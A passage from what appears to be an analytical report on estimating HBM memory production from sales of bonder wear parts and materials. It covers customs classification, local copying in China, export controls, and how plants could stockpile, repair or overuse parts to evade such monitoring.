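Nozzles and collets are the most promising parts for this. Collets change with chip size, and toolmakers sell tips made to customers' drawings as well as in standard sizes. A nozzle also has to match its chip fairly closely. One that is much too small leaves the edges of the chip unpressed, and one that is too large may touch squeezed-out film or a neighbouring stack.

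If Samsung's 121-square-millimetre HBM3E chip were square, each side would be 11.0 millimetres long. A chip with 15% more area, the growth Hsu describes, would have sides of 11.8 millimetres. A toolmaker who works to hundredths of a millimetre would notice that difference, and so could tell from orders when a plant moved to a new generation.

A part's size alone doesn't prove that it is for HBM, since many processors and other chips are also about 11 millimetres wide. The monitor would need the HBM chip's exact length and width, perhaps from taking a finished stack apart, and would have to check which other chips are nearly the same size.

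The pattern of orders could help suppliers tell HBM lines from processor packaging lines. All the memory chips in a stack are normally the same size, so an HBM line needs large numbers of nozzles and collets in one size, while a line packaging processors with several different chips needs several sizes. Very thin memory chips may also require smaller vacuum holes, because suction through a large hole can bend the chip. A single order for 40 bond heads' worth of parts that match the size of an HBM chip and have small holes would be fairly strong evidence of an HBM line.

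This test would miss some collets. A flat rubber tip can be slightly smaller than the chip it lifts, so one standard size may serve several products. A plant that wanted to hide its output could choose such a tip, or order one slightly too large and trim it.

Suppliers can learn less from sales of the other wear parts. Ejector pins are much smaller than the chips they push, so their size doesn't identify the chip. Heaters, tool holders and motors are made to fit a model of bonder rather than a particular chip. Besi's 35-millimetre heater, for example, is wide enough for an 11-millimetre memory chip or a much larger processor. Orders for these parts show at most how heavily the plant uses that model of bonder.

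A supplier may not know which of its parts are used to make HBM, because the same bonder models often bond logic chips. It could send 130 heaters to a site that makes both HBM and processor packages without knowing how many would go to each line. The monitor would need the plant's own records to subtract the heaters used for other products.

### Distributors and rival toolmakers

An order can also pass through several companies. Kulicke & Soffa sells directly and through agents and distributors, according to edgar.tools. When a distributor stocks standard tips, the toolmaker may never find out which plant uses them.

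Custom parts are easier to follow. The toolmaker must know the dimensions to make them, so it can count the nozzles it made in HBM sizes even if a distributor handles the sale, though it might not know where they went. If the distributor serves plants in two states, the monitor would need the distributor's records to divide the total between them.

A plant can also buy parts from companies other than the one that made its bonder. Suppose a plant buys 600 nozzles a year from Hanmi, then switches to a cheaper rival for 180 of them. Hanmi's sales to the plant fall by 30% although the plant's output hasn't changed. Independent toolmakers such as Micro-Mechanics and Nuponcorp already sell tools of this general kind, so a monitor would need records from all of them.

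It is unclear how many sellers that means. Micro-Mechanics believes that only a handful of suppliers can meet the chip industry's newest demands for precision, cleanliness and measurement. The company benefits from saying so, but HBM nozzles do need to be flat to about a micrometre, which must exclude some workshops. Rubber tips are probably easier to make, so more companies could sell them.

One supplier may also make the same tool in several countries. Micro-Mechanics has factories in Singapore, Malaysia, China, the Philippines and the United States, and says customers increasingly want suppliers with the same capabilities in more than one place. A monitor who collected order data only from the Singapore factory could miss tools that the company's Chinese factory made for a Chinese plant.

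If a toolmaker did cooperate, its records would be fairly up to date. Micro-Mechanics held S$4.9 million of inventory at the end of June 2026, or 6.5% of annual sales (about 24 days' worth), so it can't have been producing far ahead of its orders. Its customers may still store the tools before using them.

### Customs codes

Customs statistics could cover suppliers who refuse to cooperate, because importers have to declare goods whoever made them. Most countries classify goods under the Harmonized System, a list of six-digit codes that the World Customs Organization maintains. Governments can add their own digits.

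Heading 8486 covers machines for making semiconductors, and code 8486.40 within it includes those that assemble chips. The United States has a subdivision of this code for die-attaching machines and wire bonders, which would help a monitor count imported bonders but not distinguish TC bonders from the rest.

Bonder parts are harder to find because code 8486.90 covers parts and accessories for all the machines under the heading, from wafer etchers to display-making equipment. A large chipmaking country probably imports billions of dollars' worth of goods under this code each year, while the plant in the earlier example spends less than a million dollars on nozzles and collets.

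Many bonder parts don't belong under that code. The notes to the Harmonized System exclude ceramic machine parts from the machinery chapter, so a ceramic nozzle would normally fall under heading 6909, with ceramic laboratory ware and other technical ceramics. Soft rubber parts go under heading 4016, which also includes gaskets, floor mats and erasers. A heater may count as an electric heating resistor under 8516.80, and a motor falls under 8501. One bonder's wear parts could therefore appear in four or five unrelated sets of figures.

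| Item | Likely customs code | What else the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| TC bonder | 8486.40 | Other chip-assembly machines, wafer-handling and mask-making equipment |
| Metal collet or tool holder | 8486.90 | Parts for all semiconductor and display-making machines |
| Ceramic nozzle | 6909 | Laboratory ware and other technical ceramics |
| Rubber collet | 4016 | Gaskets, mats, erasers and other rubber articles |
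| Ceramic heater | 8516.80 or 8486.90 | Heating elements of many kinds, or all semiconductor machine parts |
| NCF | 3919, 3920 or 3921, possibly 3506 | Adhesive tapes, other plastic films, or glues |

The codes for film are just as broad. Customs officers could classify NCF as a self-adhesive film, another kind of plastic film or a prepared adhesive, and two countries might decide differently. The film for a million 12-high stacks contains about 25 litres of adhesive in the most favourable case. Assuming the adhesive is one and a half times as dense as water, the film weighs less than 40 kilograms without its backing sheets, while national imports of plastic film run to thousands of tonnes.

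Trade statistics also leave out goods that don't cross a border. Hanmi's sales of nozzles to SK hynix inside South Korea create no customs record, and neither do sales of tools that a foreign supplier makes in China for Chinese customers.

The individual declarations behind the statistics are more detailed. They usually name the sender and receiver and describe the goods, so a customs authority could search for every shipment from a known nozzle maker to a known memory plant. A monitor with access to these files could check whether a toolmaker had reported all of its exports. But the descriptions are often short. "Ceramic parts" could mean 50 HBM nozzles or 50 insulators for a furnace, and the monitor would again need the drawing to tell them apart.

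## Making the parts locally

Supplier records and customs files help a monitor only while a plant buys its parts from companies the monitor can reach. Take the plant that wears out 600 nozzles a year building 5 million 12-high stacks, and suppose its government declares only 2 million. The plant could order 240 nozzles abroad, enough for 2 million stacks, and get the other 360 from a workshop at home, so the order data would support the false figure.

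### How hard each item is to copy

The table lists the items from easiest to hardest to make locally, and this order is a judgement. The times are rough estimates because HBM makers don't appear to publish how long they take to qualify (test and approve) a new source of parts.

| Item | Usual material | Requirement | Hardest thing to learn | Estimated time to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ejector pins and collets | Tungsten carbide for pins; rubber, PEEK or steel for collets | Lift a 30-micrometre chip without cracking or marking it | Smooth pin tips, and a rubber that leaves no residue | 1 to 3 months |
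| Tool holder | Varies | Hold the nozzle level through millions of heat cycles | Which material and joint resist cracking | 3 to 6 months |
| Nozzle | Usually ceramic | Flat to about 1 micrometre | Keeping it flat when hot | 2 to 6 months |
| Moulding compound for MR-MUF | Resin with fine mineral particles | Flow through gaps of about 15 micrometres | Filling the gaps without trapping air or bending the stack | 9 to 18 months |
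| Fast ceramic heater | Aluminium nitride | Heat at about 200 °C per second | Joining ceramic and heating element without weak spots | 3 to 9 months |
| NCF | Adhesive film | 10 to 20 micrometres thick; firm at 80 °C, hard soon after 280 °C | Making it flow and harden at the right moments | 9 to 18 months |
| Complete bond head | Heater, cooler, sensors and motors | Place chips to within about 2 micrometres under high force | Making all the parts work together | 1 to 2 years or more |

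The parts that best indicate output are among the easiest to copy, which makes monitoring harder. Collets wear with every chip a machine lifts, but a toolmaker can mould or machine them with ordinary equipment. Heaters are much harder to copy, but each one may last for hundreds of thousands of bonds, and the same model can also be used on a processor line. NCF is hard to copy and fairly specific to HBM, but only plants that use the film process need it.

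Nozzles are of intermediate difficulty. For an 11-millimetre chip, a flatness of 1 micrometre is one part in 11,000. Skilled workshops can grind and polish ceramics that finely, but the nozzle also has to stay flat at 280 °C. A workshop could still make enough nozzles even if most failed inspection. If only one in five passed, it would have to make 1,800 to get 360 good ones. At the S$1,000 per nozzle assumed earlier, this would cost S$1.8 million, which a government could easily afford.

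The plant could test a new nozzle's effect on yield within a day or so. At 500 bonds an hour, one head completes 5,000 bonds in ten hours, enough for about 420 twelve-high stacks. About 10 of those stacks fail if 99.8% of the bonds are good, compared with about 47 if 99% are good. Measuring how long a part lasts takes from weeks for a heater like Watlow's to months for the stronger tool holder, unless engineers speed up the wear with harsher heating.

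Film and moulding compound stay in the product, so the memory maker also has to check that finished stacks survive heat and damp. Chipmakers commonly run such tests for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and if the stacks fail, the supplier has to change the formula. The company buying the memory may then run its own tests. A state making undeclared chips for its own use could skip some of these tests and accept more failures later.

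### How far China has got with HBM

China is the main case because it has a large memory industry, a shortage of HBM and a government that wants to replace foreign suppliers. Its largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). CXMT earned 10% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*.

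Reports disagree about China's progress with HBM. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) relayed a claim by EE Times China that the country's leading DRAM maker had begun mass production of HBM2, an older generation, in late 2024. But Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (November 2026) reported that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. The later report is probably more reliable, since companies and journalists often use "mass production" loosely.

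CXMT's schedule for HBM3 seems to have slipped. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reported that CXMT planned to mass-produce it in 2026 and had sent samples to Chinese chip designers, including Huawei. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had aimed for the first half of 2026 but had not placed any orders for mass production. Li (2026), in *CXMT IPO leaves HBM off the funding list*, reported that when CXMT sold shares in July 2026, HBM was not among the projects it was raising money for.

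By late October, however, CXMT was preparing to make HBM3E. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the company had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers, and one expected limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK hynix. In tests, the product performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. The Tom's Hardware article *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes the work as risk production, a limited run before the process has proved reliable, and says mass production could follow in 2027.

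CXMT has several possible packaging partners. Tongfu Microelectronics has been moving into HBM assembly, according to Tom's Hardware. JCET, another packaging company, showed an HBM3E design in 2026, but Wccftech reports that it can't manufacture the design itself. Huawei already ships its own kinds of HBM without naming the maker, as Downing notes. A monitor comparing part orders with Chinese output would therefore first have to find out where Huawei's stacks come from.

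Which consumables can be used to estimate output also depends on the bonding route. DIGITIMES's *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* reported that CXMT planned to use MR-MUF for HBM3. If it does the same for HBM3E, its lines will need liquid moulding compound and flux but no NCF. NCF, the item that is both hard to copy and closely tied to HBM, would then be no use for estimating CXMT's output.

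A third company, Wuhan Xinxin (XMC), is developing HBM packaging with hybrid bonding. Tom's Hardware reports that XMC bought equipment for around 3,000 wafers a month. If these are memory wafers with 500 usable chips each, that is enough for 125,000 twelve-high stacks a month before losses. XMC's parent, YMTC, has used hybrid bonding for years to make storage chips, but it joins whole wafers instead of single chips.

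If XMC stacked memory by joining whole wafers, no machine would pick up individual chips to build the stack, so the line would need neither collets nor nozzles for that step. Its output then couldn't be estimated even from collets, which can be used for this on every other bonding route. A serious drawback of joining wafers is that the maker can't leave out bad chips. If 90% of the chips on each wafer work, only 28% of 12-high stacks contain no bad chip. It is unclear whether XMC's HBM line will join wafers or chips.

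### Chinese makers of bonders, parts and materials

China's best-known maker of TC bonders is PrecisioNext, based in Dongguan. In May 2025 TrendForce, citing EE Times China, described it as the country's only contender but said its Loong machines were unproven in mass production and supported only a few processes, such as film bonding. Those machines would have been a poor match for CXMT's plan to use MR-MUF.

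That August, PrecisioNext said a Loong machine had completed test samples of a Chinese AI chip package. The company's press release, carried by EIN Presswire as *Domestic AI Chip Breakthrough* (2025), describes joining processors and finished memory to an interposer, so the samples don't show that the machine can build HBM stacks. The company also claims 25% higher throughput than foreign rivals, but it lists heating and cooling rates of 150 and 50 °C per second, compared with 200 and 100 on Besi's older machine. If each chip is heated and cooled by 200 °C and held at the peak for one second, the Loong would need about 6.3 seconds per chip and the Besi machine 4. The throughput claim may refer to another kind of work or to a machine with more heads.

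In October 2025 the company announced a fluxless machine, the Loong Advance, and listed HBM among its uses (Photonics Online, 2025). Other Chinese firms make related equipment. According to *Bonding and HBM equipment situation*, an unsigned post on a defence forum, Weijian Intelligent makes precise die bonders in volume that can also do thermocompression. The post is weak evidence by itself but worth following up.

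Progress on hybrid bonding looks faster, though most of the evidence again comes from the companies. Cailian Press's *拓荆科技吕光泉：Hybrid Bonding相关产品已在大规模量产 推进三维IC装备中心建设* (2026) quotes Piotech's chairman as saying that its hybrid bonding products are already in large-scale mass production, but he was not referring specifically to HBM. Maxwell has developed a hybrid bonder for memory chips, but Tom's Hardware found no sign of how ready it was. In October 2026 the equipment maker Naura said it would buy a Beijing company with expertise in aligning chips for hybrid bonding. Securities Daily's *混合键合设备国产化驶入快车道* (2026), which reported the purchase, puts Besi's share of the world market for hybrid bonders at about 70%.

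Less is public about parts and materials. Suzhou's KemaTek sells aluminium nitride heaters for machines that deposit thin films on wafers. These heaters hold a whole wafer at a steady temperature and don't have to warm by 200 °C in a second, as a die bonder's heater does, but KemaTek already knows how to shape and fire the ceramic. Jiangsu HHCK and PhiChem promote moulding compounds for advanced packaging, and Darbond makes adhesive films for attaching chips. No public report appears to confirm that any of these companies supplies an HBM line in volume.

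| Item | Chinese maker | Announced or developed | Sampled or tested | In volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC bonder | PrecisioNext, Loong | Yes | Yes, for AI chip packages | Not confirmed for HBM |
| Fluxless TC bonder | PrecisioNext, Loong Advance | Yes | Not known | Not known |
| Hybrid bonding equipment | Piotech | Yes | Not known for HBM | Claimed, but not specifically for HBM |
| Hybrid bonder | Maxwell | Yes | Not known | Not known |
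| Aluminium nitride heater | KemaTek | Yes | Not known for bonders | For deposition machines |
| HBM nozzle | None identified | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| NCF | None confirmed; Darbond makes related films | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Moulding compound | HHCK, PhiChem | Yes | Not confirmed by CXMT | Not confirmed for HBM |

China may produce nozzles and film even though their entries are blank. A bonder maker may produce nozzles in its own workshop without advertising them, and a memory maker has no reason to name its supplier.

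### The precedent of wire-bonding capillaries

Ceramic capillaries are a partial test of how fast local copies can spread. A capillary is the small, hollow tip that guides the wire on a ball bonder. Like a nozzle, it is a precise ceramic part that touches the product and wears out after many bonds, so chip plants buy capillaries in large numbers. Foreign firms such as Kulicke and Soffa long led the market, and Chinese ceramics makers, including Chaozhou Three-Circle, have since entered it.

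China's experience shows that local firms can learn to make a ceramic bonding tool as demanding as the capillary. Their share of the market is harder to establish, because there seems to be no reliable public record of it by year. There also seems to be no published comparison of the lifespan or defect rates of local and foreign capillaries. Sales figures alone would not show how fully local capillaries had replaced foreign ones, because a local maker could win half the market in simple packages while plants kept buying foreign capillaries for the finest wires.

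Replacing imported HBM nozzles with local ones would probably take longer than it did for capillaries. A new capillary maker can practise on cheap chips and sell to hundreds of plants, but a nozzle maker has only a few possible HBM customers, and each bad bond may ruin a stack of 12 chips. But a nozzle maker needs to supply far fewer parts, so a state that wanted 360 nozzles a year would need only one good workshop rather than a competitive industry.

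A plant may be able to keep its orders inside China without using a Chinese supplier, since Micro-Mechanics makes tools in Suzhou. The Chinese government could refuse to let a monitor see that factory's order records, so an agreement would have to cover suppliers' subsidiaries by name, wherever they operate.

### Export controls on parts

Export controls already give some governments records of what Chinese chip plants buy. The controls cover complete machines much better than small parts.

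The United States began restricting goods by their use on 7 October 2022. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the new rules barred American firms from knowingly supplying almost any goods or services to Chinese plants making advanced logic or memory chips. This would include a rubber collet if the seller knew where it was going. But industry sources also told CSIS that Chinese chipmakers had set up shell companies and deceived exporters to buy American equipment and components.

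New US rules on 2 December 2024 restricted HBM, added controls on equipment for making HBM and advanced packages, and extended US controls to many foreign machines. If foreign chipmaking equipment contains even one integrated circuit, the exporter has to check whether the rules apply. A complete bond head with electronic controls could meet that description, but a plain nozzle, collet or roll of film contains no chip. US controls on chipmaking machines often cover specially designed components too, so a nozzle's status may depend on whether the bonder it fits is controlled.

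It is unclear how many TC bonders are subject to American export controls. The new equipment category that CSIS singles out covers machines for making the vertical wires in a stack, not bonders. In August 2025 PrecisioNext still described an American ban on advanced TC bonders as a possibility. The rules give no general exemption to South Korea, where Hanmi is based, or to Singapore, where Micro-Mechanics is. Park, in *한미반도체, HBM5·HBM6용 와이드 TC 본더 첫 선*, puts Hanmi's share of the TC bonder market at 71.2%, so a decision by one company or government could cut off most of the foreign supply.

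The rules also treat Chinese buyers differently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), CXMT was not on the US Entity List, which names companies that need special licences, and could still buy American equipment in September 2025. That month the US government withdrew, effective 31 December 2025, a standing permission that let Samsung's and SK hynix's plants in China receive certain goods without individual licences. The Congressional Research Service also lists materials among the parts of the supply chain that remained open to China.

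Suppliers may stop selling before a rule requires it. In April 2025, TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* reported growing interest in Hanmi's bonders from Chinese memory firms. By May, EE Times China had reported that Hanmi had told Chinese customers it would halt shipments, though TrendForce treated this as a rumour. PrecisioNext's press release says ASMPT stopped supplying TC bonders to some Chinese customers, but PrecisioNext competes with ASMPT and benefits from that claim. Hanmi had not left China altogether by March 2026, when ZDNet Korea's *한미반도체, 세미콘 차이나서 2.5D TC 본더 첫 전시* reported that it was about to supply chipmakers in China and Taiwan with bonders that join processors and memory.

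### Whether controls speed up local production

American restrictions give Chinese plants a reason to buy local machines. CXMT reportedly plans to spend 34.9 billion yuan (about $5.2 billion) on more capacity, and a source cited by the South China Morning Post expects a large portion to go to Chinese equipment makers. International Business Times' *CXMT Shares Slip 1.4% as China's DRAM Champion Eyes $5.2 Billion Expansion* links this partly to the restrictions.

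However, China issued a policy in 2014, years before the recent controls, to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030, so some of the local buying would have happened anyway. The figures for CXMT cover equipment in general, and nobody seems to have measured how the controls affected local buying of bonder parts. An analyst could test this by comparing a part under controls with a similar uncontrolled one. If plants replaced foreign heaters much faster than foreign rubber collets, even though heaters are harder to make, controls would be a likely cause.

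Export controls and monitoring can work against each other. A monitor wants the state to keep buying foreign parts, because their sales records can be used to estimate output, but a threat to cut off those parts encourages the state to make its own. Announcing that nozzle orders would count as evidence could have the same effect. An agreement might reduce this incentive by guaranteeing supplies to declared plants, though a state that meant to cheat would still have a reason to make its own parts.

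### The cost of inferior parts

One reply to the copying problem is that inferior parts ruin stacks. If the share of good bonds falls from 99.8% to 99%, the share of 12-high stacks that pass falls from 97.6% to 88.6%, so the plant has to build about 10% more stacks to get the same number of good ones. The table applies the earlier yield formula to larger falls as well.

| Good bonds | 12-high stacks that pass | Chips bonded per good stack |
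|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 97.6% | 12.3 |
| 99% | 88.6% | 13.5 |
| 98% | 78.5% | 15.3 |
| 95% | 54.0% | 22.2 |
| 90% | 28.2% | 42.5 |

For a company selling HBM, even the first drop would be very expensive. A plant that built 5 million stacks a year would lose about 450,000 more of them, worth $135 million at an assumed price of $300 a stack. Getting all 600 nozzles free would save only S$600,000. Commercial plants therefore have a strong reason to stay with proven foreign nozzles, which may explain why a local maker could struggle to win its first customer.

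A state hiding part of its output would face a different choice. In the example at the start of this section, the plant uses foreign nozzles for the 2 million stacks it declares and local ones for the other 3 million. If 99% of bonds were good, about 2.66 million of the hidden stacks would pass, compared with about 2.93 million at 99.8%. The state would lose about 270,000 stacks by using the poorer nozzles, but it would still have more undeclared memory than declared.

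CXMT's plans suggest that a state or company short of HBM will accept much larger losses. Its reported yield of 20% to 30% is less than half of SK hynix's, but it is going ahead because Chinese chip designers can't get enough memory. Reuters' sources said that HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times more. If CXMT's stacks were 12 chips high and every failure came from a bad bond, that yield would mean 87% to 90% of its bonds were good. Some failures presumably have other causes, so the share of good bonds is probably higher.

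Local parts that wear out quickly would reduce output even less than ones that make bad bonds. Suppose foreign heaters last 460,000 cycles and local ones only 115,000. For 60 million bonds, the plant would need about 520 heaters instead of 130. If each change took two hours, the extra changes would take up less than 0.5% of the year's machine time on a line of 20 bonders. The state can make up for the shorter life by making more heaters, provided they still heat the chips evenly.

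Yield losses therefore make local copies unattractive to a commercial plant but are unlikely to stop a determined state. A plant with 99% good bonds would use about 10% more wafers and moulding compound per good stack, which a monitor with reliable records of both could notice. But 10% is smaller than the 16% error in the earlier estimate for a plant without its own calibration, so the extra use alone would rarely expose a hidden supply of parts.

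## Stockpiling, repairing and overusing parts

Even without its own workshops, a state can keep orders low by buying spares before anyone starts counting them, repairing worn parts, or using each part for longer. The plant in the earlier example builds 5 million stacks a year with 600 nozzles, but its government declares only 2 million stacks, so the plant can order only 240 nozzles and has to avoid ordering the other 360.

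### How long each item keeps

NCF is a partly cured resin that keeps hardening in storage. Henkel's *LOCTITE ABLESTIK NCF 218* (2018), the data sheet for a film used on chips with vertical wires, gives a shelf life of 180 days at 5 °C. Henkel recommends storing the film between −5 and +5 °C and warns that colder storage can harm it, so a plant can't simply deep-freeze it to extend its life. Henkel's *LOCTITE ABLESTIK NCF 234* (2019) gives the same 180 days for another film, and Polymer Innovation Blog gives six months as the minimum shelf life such a film should have.

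The plant in the example might use 50 kilometres of film a year, so it could usefully store at most about 25 kilometres. If the film is 0.1 millimetres thick with its backing, that is less than a cubic metre and would fit in a few large refrigerators. But about six months after its last delivery, the plant would have to stop bonding or use expired film. The maker guarantees the film for 180 days, and some older film would probably still work, but the plant would have to test it and accept the risk that it no longer flows properly around the bumps.

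Die-attach film, which glues down chips that have no solder joints beneath them, also deteriorates once it leaves cold storage. Its work life, the time it stays usable at 25 °C, is 30 days in Henkel's *LOCTITE ABLESTIK ATB 120U* (2016), 60 days in Henkel's *LOCTITE ABLESTIK ATB 125* (2014), and up to four months for a newer film in Henkel's *LOCTITE ABLESTIK ATB F100E1* (2024).

No public source seems to give the shelf life of the flux or moulding compound used on any HBM line. Similar products generally keep for six months to a year, an estimate based on common practice. Liquid compounds often need to be stored in a freezer.

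Rubber collet tips last much longer in storage. Nuponcorp Phils makes its standard tips from nitrile rubber and its high-temperature ones from Viton, a fluorocarbon rubber. In *Rubber storage & shelf life*, the seal maker PPE allows 7 years of storage for nitrile and 10 for fluorocarbon, at 15 to 25 °C and away from light and electric motors. Parts that then pass inspection and testing can be stored for another 3 or 5 years. A tip that touches a chip 30 micrometres thick may have to meet a stricter standard than a seal, but even half these times would allow a reserve of several years.

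Ceramic and metal parts hardly age in a clean, dry store, but they become useless when the chip or the bonder changes. If the sides of a memory chip grew from 11.0 to 11.8 millimetres, as in the earlier example, an old nozzle would leave a strip 0.4 millimetres wide unpressed along each edge. A state that expected this could order nozzles slightly too large and grind them to size later, or keep building the older chip.

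| Item | Storage | How long it keeps | What makes it unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | −5 to +5 °C | 180 days | Slow hardening |
| Flux and moulding compound | Often cold | About 6 to 12 months (estimate) | Drying or hardening |
| Nitrile rubber tips | 15 to 25 °C | 7 years, plus 3 after tests | Cracks, hardening or stickiness |
| Fluorocarbon rubber tips | 15 to 25 °C | 10 years, plus 5 after tests | Cracks, hardening or stickiness |
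| Nozzles, heaters, pins and tool holders | Clean and dry | Probably decades | A new chip size or bonder model |

Materials can also go off the market. The distributor CAPLINQ sold NCF 218, a film for stacking memory chips, but now lists it as no longer available. A plant that relied on this film could have stockpiled at most about six months' supply.

### A three-year reserve of nozzles

For the plant in the example, a three-year reserve is 1,800 nozzles. If the plant builds up this reserve over three years, it receives 1,200 nozzles a year and wears out 600. A monitor who assumed that all 1,200 wore out would estimate output at 10 million stacks a year, twice the true figure. Counting machines wouldn't reveal the error, because the 20 bonders in the earlier example could make up to 22.7 million stacks a year with film. The plant could then use the reserve to build 15 million stacks over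 three years without ordering any nozzles, and would appear to have shut down.

The reserve lasts longer if the plant uses it only for undeclared stacks. If those stacks use 360 nozzles a year, a reserve of 1,800 lasts five years. During that time the plant orders 240 nozzles a year, the same number as an honest plant making 2 million stacks.

Buying the reserve under monitoring would make output look higher, when the state wants it to look lower. The plant could hide a small excess within the monitor's error (16% in the earlier example), but at 60 extra nozzles a year, or 10%, it would need 30 years to collect 1,800. The main danger is therefore the stock that a plant already holds when an agreement begins.

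Such a stock would be easy to hide. If a nozzle 11 millimetres square is assumed to be 5 millimetres thick, 1,800 of them contain about 1.1 litres of ceramic. In individual padded boxes of 50 cubic centimetres, they would take up 90 litres, about as much as a large suitcase.

Cost would not stop a state either. No maker appears to publish a nozzle price, but at the S$1,000 assumed earlier, the reserve would cost S$1.8 million. Even at ten times that price, the reserve would cost less than 0.5% of the value of 15 million stacks at $300 each.

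However, a plant on the film route that has stockpiled nozzles still needs fresh film every few months. If film deliveries continue after nozzle orders stop, the plant is probably still building stacks. On the MR-MUF route, a monitor could track moulding compound and flux instead, but these are harder to tie to HBM.

### Repairing and reusing parts

A plant could also have worn nozzles reground. A nozzle that is out of flat by 3 micrometres may be too uneven for HBM, but a workshop could flatten it by grinding a few micrometres off its face. The bond head controls its own height, so it could probably adjust to a slightly thinner nozzle. To manage with 240 new nozzles instead of 600, the plant would need to regrind each nozzle an average of 1.5 times, so that each lasted for 2.5 normal lifetimes on average.

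There seems to be no public evidence that HBM plants repair worn nozzles, or of how long a reground nozzle lasts. Repairing ceramic parts is ordinary practice elsewhere in chipmaking, where specialist firms clean and recoat parts from wafer-etching machines. Recoating a nozzle would help only if it was originally coated.

Cleaning is simpler than regrinding and would be enough for nozzles that are dirty but still flat. Suppose half of the discarded nozzles have only adhesive stuck to them, and cleaning gives each of these one more full life. The plant then gets an average of 1.5 lives from each new nozzle and needs 400 a year instead of 600, so an estimate based on its nozzle purchases would be a third too low.

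Some bonding tools, such as Besi's, have the heater built in. A plant that learned to replace only the heater could stop ordering most complete tools and instead buy ceramic heaters from a company that doesn't sell bonders. A monitor who counted only complete tools would miss these purchases.

Taking parts from idle bonders works poorly for nozzles. A two-head bonder has only two nozzles, so the plant would have to strip 180 bonders a year to get 360. Stripping bonders works better for parts that last longer. If tool holders last 2 million cycles, a plant making 60 million bonds a year wears out 30 of them, and 15 idle bonders could supply a year's replacements.

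A used bonder likewise brings few wear parts unless the seller includes its spares, but it increases the number of stacks a plant can make. If the monitor doesn't know about the machine, its upper estimate of output will be too low. In early 2023, traders in second-hand chipmaking machines reported many more enquiries, according to Pan's *Tech war* in the South China Morning Post. There seems to be no similar report about TC bonders, though Intel's large surplus in 2022 suggests that used ones could become available.

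### Running parts past their limit

The plant could instead use each nozzle for 250,000 bonds rather than 100,000. It would then need only 240 nozzles a year, but worn nozzles would probably make more bad bonds. If 99.8% of each nozzle's first 100,000 bonds were good and 98% of the rest were, about 4.3 million of the 5 million stacks would pass, compared with 4.9 million when the plant replaces nozzles on time. The state would lose almost 600,000 stacks but still have more than twice as many as it declared.

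The plant could also combine several smaller changes. If cleaning gives each nozzle an average of 1.5 lives and the plant runs each life to 167,000 bonds, it again needs only 240 new nozzles a year. An outsider might see both changes as ordinary cost-cutting.

A plant could order fewer collets by switching to harder tips, which last longer. EESemi's *Die Attach Tools* lists tungsten carbide as a tip material but notes that it can damage the chip's surface, in which case plants should use plastic. Carbide is probably a poor match for thin memory chips, so the harm from broken chips might outweigh the benefit of fewer visible orders.

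A plant could also bond more slowly, since gentler heating could make heaters last longer. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) argues, in discussing ways around export controls on Hanmi's machines, that older bonders can run slower without much effect on cost. The plant would need more machine time, however, and slow heating can remelt solder lower in the stack.

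Repair and overuse cause errors only if they change after inspectors have measured part life. If inspectors divide the plant's bonds by the number of new nozzles it used, the result already reflects any cleaning or regrinding the plant does. If the plant starts regrinding the following year, its nozzles last longer and the old figure underestimates its output.

### Documented cases of stockpiling

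Chinese chipmakers have already bought large reserves of spare parts. *China’s SMIC stockpiles chip equipment to counter US restrictions*, an autumn 2020 Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA, cites industry sources who said that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had bought more than a year's supply of consumable parts. The sources also said SMIC was working with other Chinese chipmakers on a shared reserve and had set up a central warehouse. An inspector who checked only SMIC's own stores would have missed any parts it kept in that warehouse.

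A source at an American equipment maker said SMIC had ordered more machines than its expansion plans required. The evidence available to outsiders was less clear. SMIC had raised its planned investment for the year from $3.1 billion to $6.7 billion, which could have meant either growth or stockpiling, and its co-chief executive had denied stepping up purchases because of a possible US clampdown. One source said the company had been on high alert since the start of the year, but Nikkei's report came out only after the US had restricted sales to SMIC in a letter of 25 September.

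In early 2023, customs figures seemed to contradict reports of stockpiling. Pan's sources said that a Beijing chip equipment firm had "filled several large warehouses" with materials and components, including some that were not under US controls. China had imported 4,789 chipmaking machines in December 2022, 35.3% fewer than a year earlier, and Pan noted there was little hard data to show stockpiling. But the import figures counted machines, which cost far more than parts, so parts could easily have piled up while machine imports fell.

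Cao, also in the South China Morning Post, reported that China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose to $4.3 billion in October 2023, from $2.4 billion a year earlier, and attributed the rise to stockpiling. But a monthly import total can't show how many of the machines went into storage.

Buyers also stockpile finished HBM. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others had been buying more Samsung HBM since early that year (*Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*, Dawn, 2024). China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, but Reuters found the size of the stockpile hard to estimate.

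Thirteen months later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated that China had bought 13 million stacks in total, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in the month after the United States announced HBM controls on 2 December 2024, before full compliance became mandatory on 31 December. Those 7 million stacks are more than the plant in the example makes in a year.

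A count of nozzles sold to Chinese plants would have missed all 13 million HBM stacks that China bought, because foreign companies made them. A state could also build a stockpile by running its own plants at full speed before an agreement starts. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China's foreign HBM to run out by the end of the year and CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. At that rate, CXMT would need six and a half years to make 13 million stacks. A later analysis by Epoch AI names HBM as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production, which is consistent with the stockpile having run down.

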